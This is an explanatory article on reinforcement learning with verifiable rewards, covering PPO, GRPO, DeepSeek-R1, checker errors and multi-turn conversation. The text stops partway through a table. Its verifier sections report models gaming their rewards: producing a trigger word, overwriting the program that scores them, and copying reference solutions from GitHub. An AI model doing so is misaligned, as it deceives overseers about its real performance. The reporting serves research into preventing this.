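# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and its limits in multi-turn conversation

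## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a school mathematics problem, and the program checks each result against a fixed standard, such as a reference answer or a set of software tests. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The name dates from November 2024, and the method soon became a standard way to train models that reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known early example.

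Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a form of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, sorts post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies. Preference tuning steers it toward replies that another trained model rates highly. In RLVR, a program called the verifier computes the score, known as a verifiable reward, without relying on a learned model or human opinion. This works well for arithmetic problems, but a conversation with a person seldom ends in anything a program can score, which causes much of the difficulty in applying RLVR to conversation. The training algorithms add to the difficulty because they have to turn a single score into changes to everything the model wrote.

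### One training step

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the reply. *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. The policy is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

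A training step begins with sampling: the current policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and each of these attempts is a rollout. A scoring rule then gives each rollout a number, the reward. In RLVR this is usually an outcome reward, a single score at the end with nothing for the steps on the way. Last comes the update, which shifts $\theta$ so that the better rollouts become more probable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimate of the direction to move in as

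$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the change in the parameters that raises the probability of token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. It is multiplied by the advantage $\hat A_t$, which measures how much better that token turned out than expected. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Summing over all $N$ tokens in the batch and dividing by $N$ gives the average. The model sees no worked solutions at this stage, so it has to produce a good reply at least occasionally for the update to have anything to reinforce.

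Training compares each reward with an expected reward, called a baseline, because raw rewards make the updates noisy. If every reply to an easy prompt earns 1, raw rewards raise the probability of every sampled reply, by amounts that depend mostly on which replies happened to be sampled. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the reply removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of the update. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms used in most RLVR, differ mainly in how they get the baseline.

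### From human feedback to a verifier

RLVR grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example replies written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a higher number for replies that people would probably prefer. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model.

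Contractors preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But the training signal was noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models were just under 70% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors who weren't in their training data. A policy trained long enough against such a reward model can find replies that the reward model overrates, so Ouyang and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from the model it started as.

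Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an open set of models, data and training recipes from the Allen Institute for AI, kept the RLHF objective and changed one term in it. Where RLHF has the reward model's score, they put a verification function $v$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, v(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

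The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over replies $y$ that the policy writes to the prompt $x$. A correct reply receives a reward of $\alpha$, which the team set to 10 after pilot runs and did not tune further. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own replies, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain reply, the logarithm is 4.6. At $\beta = 0.05$, one of the values the team tried, the penalty for that reply is 0.23, compared with the reward of 10 for a correct reply.

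The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts of three kinds. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the verifier takes the last number in the reply and compares it with the known answer. For MATH, a set of harder problems, it extracts the answer and applies somewhat looser matching. The remaining prompts combine an instruction with a constraint on the form of the reply, and each type of constraint has its own checking function; the matching test set is IFEval. Lambert and colleagues started from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and trained them with PPO. Scores before and after the RLVR stage, in percent, were these:

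| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| 70 billion | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| 405 billion | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

The experiment that gave the method its name produced modest gains. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed flat, probably because it was already near the maximum. The largest gain, by the 405-billion model on MATH, was partly a recovery, since preference tuning had lowered that model's score from 63.4 to 59.9. Across the whole test suite, the average score rose by 0.4 points for the 8-billion model and 0.1 for the 70-billion model.

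In one side experiment, adding the reward model's score to the verifier's made the results noisier, and the verifier alone did better on GSM8K. In another, lowering $\beta$, which lets the policy drift further from the starting model, usually reduced the average score across all tests. Even with an exact reward, some 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K while getting worse at other tasks.

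Later work often drops the penalty anyway. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. DAPO's developers were targeting competition mathematics, whereas Lambert and colleagues were training a general assistant, which drift can harm more.

### The practice is older than the name

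Ten months before Tülu 3, Luong and colleagues at ByteDance used PPO to train models on mathematics problems, computing the reward by comparing each answer with the known one instead of using a reward model. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer that was at least a number could earn 0.1, and a reply without an extractable answer earned 0. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLLAMA solved 53.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 43.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. In the Tülu 3 paper, Lambert and colleagues acknowledge earlier work of this kind on mathematics and present their contribution as extending it to several skills within a general training recipe.

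*DeepSeekMath* (2024) appeared a month after ReFT and introduced GRPO. Its GRPO runs used a learned reward model, which was trained on labels from a rule that checked answers, so the verifier affected the policy only indirectly. Accounts of RLVR often trace the method to this paper, but the now usual combination of GRPO with the verifier's score as the reward came later.

### PPO: a limit on each update, and a critic

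Generating rollouts is slow, so it pays to make several updates from each batch. The danger is that the policy moves a long way from the version that wrote the batch, and the advantages then describe a model that no longer exists. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) guards against this by tracking, for each token, the ratio between its new probability and its old one, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximising

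$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token starts at probability 0.50 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.60 does not improve the objective further. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.40 brings no further improvement. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so the full correction still applies if the policy has moved the wrong way. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while using no limit averaged −0.39.

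PPO normally gets its advantages from a critic, a second model that learns to predict future reward from the present state. Write $V(s_t)$ for that prediction. The surprise at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that step and $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose the critic puts the chance of a correct answer at 0.4 before a line of algebra and at 0.7 after it. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward yet, that line has earned +0.3, long before the verifier sees the final answer. The usual advantage estimate adds up these surprises from step $t$ onward, giving less weight to the later ones. A good critic can therefore tell the useful parts of a reply from the useless ones.

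*DeepSeekMath* notes that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. The critic also has to learn a prediction for every token from a reward that usually arrives only at the last one. Tülu 3 still relied partly on learned preferences, since its critic started as a copy of a general reward model, which gave better results than starting from the policy.

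### GRPO: a group instead of a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ replies and uses their average reward as the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The objective is still clipped as in PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

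Take a smaller group of eight answers to one problem, two correct and six wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two sides balance, since two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58 apart from rounding. Paying 10 for a correct answer, as in Tülu 3, would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the scale. Only the pattern of right and wrong matters:

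| Correct out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

Every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If one of the two correct answers includes a pointless detour, the tokens in the detour get +1.73 along with the rest. If a wrong answer has nine sound lines and a mistake in the tenth, all ten lines get −0.58. Some of this evens out over many samples, since sound lines also appear in correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* tested a finer signal, in which a learned model scored each reasoning step. This worked better than a single score at the end, but it again relies on a learned model to judge the work.

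*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces two biases to the divisions in GRPO's formula. The original objective divides by the number of tokens in each reply, so a short correct answer gets a stronger push per token than a long one, and a long wrong answer gets a weaker push down per token than a short one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a question's weight depend on its difficulty. Dr. GRPO, the variant that came out of this work, drops the division by the standard deviation.

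### Groups that give no signal

In the first and last rows of the table, which matter a great deal in practice, all eight answers receive the same reward, either 0 because they all fail or 1 because they all succeed. Every reward then equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations such as the one in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage exactly 0. The eight attempts then contribute nothing to the reward-driven update.

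Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this precise. For right-or-wrong rewards, and leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, they prove that a prompt's GRPO update equals

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct answers and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradient directions of the correct and the wrong answers. The standard deviation $\sigma$ scales the whole update: it peaks at an even split and vanishes when the answers all agree. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of such a silent group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight that is under 1% at even odds, but 66% for a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put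 the share of silent groups at 44%.

DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards the groups that provide no training signal and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. Training the base model Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO brought it to 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50%. The developers added the changes one after another, so it is hard to say how much of the final gain depends on the earlier ones.

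Discarding prompts also makes it harder to learn from difficult problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, the hardest prompts are almost always discarded, which narrows training to problems of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that even when a single correct answer keeps a hard prompt in training, dynamic sampling makes poor use of that answer, and proposes giving it a larger advantage. *Reinforce-Ada* instead proposes sampling more answers where success is rare, but the number needed grows quickly. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem the policy solves half the time needs 11 answers to yield 95% of the update that a very large group would give, while a problem it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

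## Why do verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code?

Sampling 69 answers to one hard problem is practical only if every attempt can start from the same place and scoring an attempt takes very little work. Problems in mathematics and programming usually meet both conditions. They also suit verifiable rewards because the prompt contains all the information needed, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and nobody else acts while the model works.

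Two worked examples in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, show all five. In the mathematics problem, positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ add up to 17, and $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

The model has to find the one $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number. Some algebra gives $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$, and the answer is 12, since $12^4+289=145^2$. The programming task is to write a Python class named Dictionary that stores words with their definitions. Looking up a missing word, such as Banana, must return "Can't find entry for Banana".

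| Property | Mathematics problem | Programming task |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt holds all the information needed | The formula and the total of 17 are enough to find $n$ | The prompt gives the method names and the wording of the message |
| Checking is cheap | Compare one number with 12 | Look up a few words and compare the text that comes back |
| The check depends on nobody's opinion | 12 is correct whoever reads the solution | The text matches or it doesn't |
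| Every attempt can start from the same point | The same prompt goes in each time | The same prompt and an empty class go in each time |
| Nobody else acts during the attempt | The equation stays as it is while the model works | Python runs the same code in the same way |

The programming task doesn't specify whether "Apple" and "apple" count as the same word. In DeepSeek's example solution, the model flags this and assumes that they differ. With a real client, it might be better to ask. Here nobody can answer, and a wrong guess results in a failed test at most.

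Fast checking matters because training can involve millions of answers. In DeepSeek's main experiment, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. But some parts of mathematics and programming are much harder to check than others. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is difficult to determine, and it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long to run.

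Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, define RLVR by its independence from opinion. OpenAI's contractors, by comparison, often disagreed about which reply was better. People still use judgement when they write the reference answer or choose the tests, but they do so before training starts, and any mistake they make applies to every attempt.

The last two properties make GRPO's comparison within a group fair. If eight attempts start from the same prompt and nothing outside the model changes, any difference in their true quality comes from the tokens the policy wrote. A mathematics problem meets this condition automatically, but software can behave differently from one run to the next. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which presents a large collection of software repair tasks, therefore ran each candidate task three times and kept only those with identical test outcomes.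 *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for building verifiers, examined 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from GitHub, and excluded two because the verdicts changed between repeats.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published its paper in January 2025, and the combination of a verifier with GRPO soon spread to most open reasoning models. In the central experiment, DeepSeek trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its 671-billion-parameter base model. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human-written solutions would limit what the model could discover.

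The reward was the sum of two equally weighted rule-based scores, one for accuracy and one for format. A program scored accuracy by comparing the final answer with the reference answer or running the code against tests. Another rule scored format by checking that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags, separate from the answer. Neither score depended on how the model reasoned.

On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for human competitors. The model's replies also grew longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches. Accuracy and reply length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so the final score depended on that maximum as well as on the reward.

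DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek had no reliable rule for scoring responses to requests such as creative writing, so it trained DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, against reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. DeepSeek found that training against them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

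R1-Zero had other problems too. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek added readable example solutions, another round of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples before that final stage. Scores at three points, in percent, show what the different kinds of training contributed:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before its final stage | R1 |
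|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition | 88.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| IFEval, instructions with checkable constraints | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, open-ended requests | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

With rule-based rewards alone, R1-Zero scored close to the final R1 on AIME and well above it on the Chinese competition. These rewards helped much less with open-ended requests, where the large gains came with fine-tuning and the final stage. The ArenaHard gain warrants some caution because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that another DeepSeek model made using ArenaHard's prompt format. These tests are also weak evidence about longer conversations. The 800,000 examples averaged 1.0 rounds of dialogue, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1 in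 multi-turn use.

### Correct answers that a checker rejects

A verifier is an ordinary program that can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. The success of rule-based rewards nevertheless encouraged the belief that a policy cannot fool a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an earlier survey that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that nobody can trick a compiler or a proof checker.

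In mathematics, a checker's mistake is usually a false negative, in which it rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the reference says "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four training sets. Answers that a checker accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

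*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong. For 38.5% of them, two language models both labelled the answer correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. This figure does not conflict with Huang and colleagues' 14%, because it is a share of rejected answers and theirs is a share of correct ones.

Checkers can reject correct answers over trivial differences in how they are written. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known answers without changing the mathematics and ran them through four checkers. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one common configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop or a new line was often enough to cause a rejection. Models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the figures indicate how fragile the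 checkers are, not how often they fail in training.

When the checker rejects a correct answer, GRPO treats that answer as wrong in training. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the checker rejects one because of a full stop. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65, while the equally good rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. If the checker rejects both, the group gives no training signal. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% for the language models.

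As a remedy, Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. The trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. Some other model-based checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy learned to produce wrong answers that they accepted.

### Wrong answers that pass

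Mathematics checkers sometimes accept wrong answers too. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several before training and found that two of them more often accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. One of Xin's four checkers allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted answers that were off by one only when the correct number was 10,000 or more.

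False positives are more common in code, because a handful of tests cannot cover everything a program might do. In the dictionary task, a program that returns the right text for Apple and Banana but fails on every other word would pass a test suite that tries only those two words. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which an automated attacker, allowed several tries, found a patch for 28.5% of the sampled tasks that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. This is the share of tasks whose tests can be exploited, not the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass. Asking a language model to write better tests did not reliably help, since 61.9% of the repaired test suites in the audit rejected the correct patch.

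In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how weak tests affect training. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python tasks, using five random seeds. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's from a newer set of about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the copy trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher.

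Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which the weak tests had rewarded a program that failed the stronger ones. About 48% of these programs were wrong, so the small difference was not because the accepted programs were harmless. Most of the other cases reflected problems with the test suites. But the share of wrong programs that earned a reward was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. Training seems to have kept existing errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests, although a larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

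### When a policy learns to exploit the check

Gupta and Joshi argue that what matters most is whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. Random errors are comparatively mild, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. The expected reward is then $\rho^+$ for a wrong answer and $1-\rho^-$ for a correct one, and the difference between them is

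$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has $J = 0.86$, so correct answers still earn much more reward on average than wrong ones. If the checker misjudges 40% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, $J$ falls to 0.2, but the update still points the right way on average. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and the calculation predicts only slower learning.

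Errors that the policy can trigger at will are much more damaging. Another experiment in the review used arithmetic tasks and a checker that deliberately accepted wrong answers if they contained the trigger "python". The policy learned to produce the trigger, and its real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

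Gupta and Joshi also describe models that found such shortcuts in more realistic tasks. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only the labels they assigned to the examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels one by one without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In a programming experiment, the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. Phi-4-mini ended up exploiting this in 99.9% of its attempts, while solving 1.2% of the problems.

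A model can also pass tests by copying the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the revised version of a coding benchmark with 731 tasks, reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. This happened during evaluation, but a policy with the same access during training would earn a full reward for copying. Stronger tests would not have helped, since the copied code was correct. The developers had to cut off network access and remove the repositories' version history, which also contained the solutions. They also made the verifier undo any edits to the tests before scoring, instead of relying on an instruction not to edit them.

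Cheating is harder with formal proofs, but they have a similar weakness. The proof checker Lean verifies that a proof supports a formal statement but, as Gupta and Joshi point out, not that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even with a perfect verifier, a higher score leaves open what the model has learned. R1-Zero's rise on AIME could mean that it came to solve problems that were previously beyond it, or that it now regularly finds solutions it used to find only occasionally. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$,

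$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time before training, then solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the original model has a 96% chance of solving each one, while the trained model almost always solves the first and never the second, for an average of 50%.

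In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that RLVR-trained models in several model families did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse when both had many. They concluded that RLVR, as researchers then practised it, mostly made models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce.

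One objection is that pass@k overstates the base model's ability, since a flawed argument will sometimes reach the right number if the model tries often enough. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and found that the RLVR-trained model kept its advantage. Another objection is that most training runs are too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

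DeepSeek's explanation is consistent with both views. DeepSeek credits reinforcement learning with developing new reasoning strategies, but also notes that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and could already generate plausible solutions for training to select from.

Some reported gains may have little to do with the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reasons, but memorisation is one possible explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. This weakens much of the evidence on both sides, since 44 of the 46 studies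 in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

On balance, the evidence suggests that short runs make existing abilities more reliable. That is valuable in itself, because a user normally sees one answer rather than the best of 64. The ProRL result suggests that longer and more varied training can do more than improve reliability, at least for small models.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks in late 2026

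DeepSeek warned in 2025 that its method would be hard to scale up for tasks such as writing, which lack a dependable reward. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They acknowledge rapid progress where success is easy to verify and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they worry that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use these easy-to-verify tasks.

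Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing AI agents on longer, messier work. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that frontier agents had produced. This early evidence covers one kind of work, and it does not show how much of the gap comes from training on verifiable rewards and how much from open-ended research being harder.

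## What changes when one answer becomes a conversation?

In a conversation, a language model's reply affects what the person writes next, whereas a mathematics problem stays the same whatever the model does. For example, someone might ask for help planning a trip to Lisbon without mentioning that they have €800 to spend and are free only from 12 to 16 May. Their next message will depend on whether the model suggests a week in July that costs €1,400 or first asks about money and dates.

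### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning can describe this exchange in the terms it uses for a single answer, but with larger units. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write a conversation as a series of turns, each pairing a user's message $u_t$ with the model's reply $m_t$. At turn $t$, the state is everything written so far:

$$s_t = (u_1, m_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, m_{t-1}, u_t)$$

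The action is the whole reply $m_t$, which the policy draws with probability $\pi_\theta(m_t \mid s_t)$. The user's next message then completes the transition to a new state. It depends on the conversation so far and on what the user wants, which we can call $g$:

$$u_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, m_t, g)$$

The policy never observes $g$ directly, so this is a partially observable decision problem. For the trip, $g$ includes the €800 budget and the dates in May, but the opening message mentions only Lisbon. A reply can therefore be useful just for the information it elicits. For example, the policy can ask about the budget before planning anything, because the user's answer rules out most of the bad plans.

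Given $g$ and the opening message, the probability of a conversation with $T$ turns is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(m_t \mid s_t)\ \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(u_{t+1} \mid s_t, m_t, g)$$

Only the first product depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, so training adjusts the probabilities of the model's own tokens and treats the user's messages as given. The update rule for single answers still works, but every rollout needs user messages, which a simulated user usually writes during training.

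Two of the five properties that make mathematics and code suitable for verifiable rewards are clearly missing here. The prompt lacks information the model needs, and another party acts during the attempt. The other three hold in part. A program can add up prices and compare dates with little compute, but whether the person would enjoy the trip is a matter of opinion. Every attempt can start from the same opening message, but the attempts diverge after the first reply.

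This divergence weakens GRPO's comparison within a group. Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts of the trip conversation, and in two of them the user happens to mention the budget early. If only those two end in an affordable plan, each gets an advantage of +1.73, even if the model's replies were no better than in the other six. Such luck averages out over many groups, but it makes each update noisier.

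### What happens when a task arrives in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much models' performance drops when the user reveals a task gradually. They split instructions from existing single-turn tests into pieces. In one GSM8K problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited them by hand.

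They prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools ("actions"), solving word problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. GPT-4o-mini played the user and had the full instruction. Each turn, it revealed at most one piece, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. If a model asked about the trip's budget, the simulated user would normally reveal the budget next.

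The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces of the instruction, and the model received the score of its best attempt. This favoured the split version, because a model given the full instruction had only one attempt. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that the simulation made errors in fewer than 5% of them and that these errors hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

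The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with ten runs for each instruction and setting. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. Scores for five of the models, out of 100, show the change from the full instruction to the split one:

| Model | Python | Database | Actions | Table description | Word problems | Summary | Average share of score kept |
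|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.4 → 21.7 | 64.1 → 25.9 | 82.9 → 45.5 | 13.7 → 13.3 | 63.9 → 37.4 | 7.6 → 3.4 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 → 72.6 | 93.0 → 46.0 | 94.7 → 62.9 | 54.6 → 28.6 | 91.7 → 70.7 | 26.5 → 13.3 | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 → 68.1 | 97.3 → 43.8 | 97.8 → 36.3 | 54.8 → 46.2 | 90.2 → 64.3 | 31.2 → 24.9 | 64.5% |
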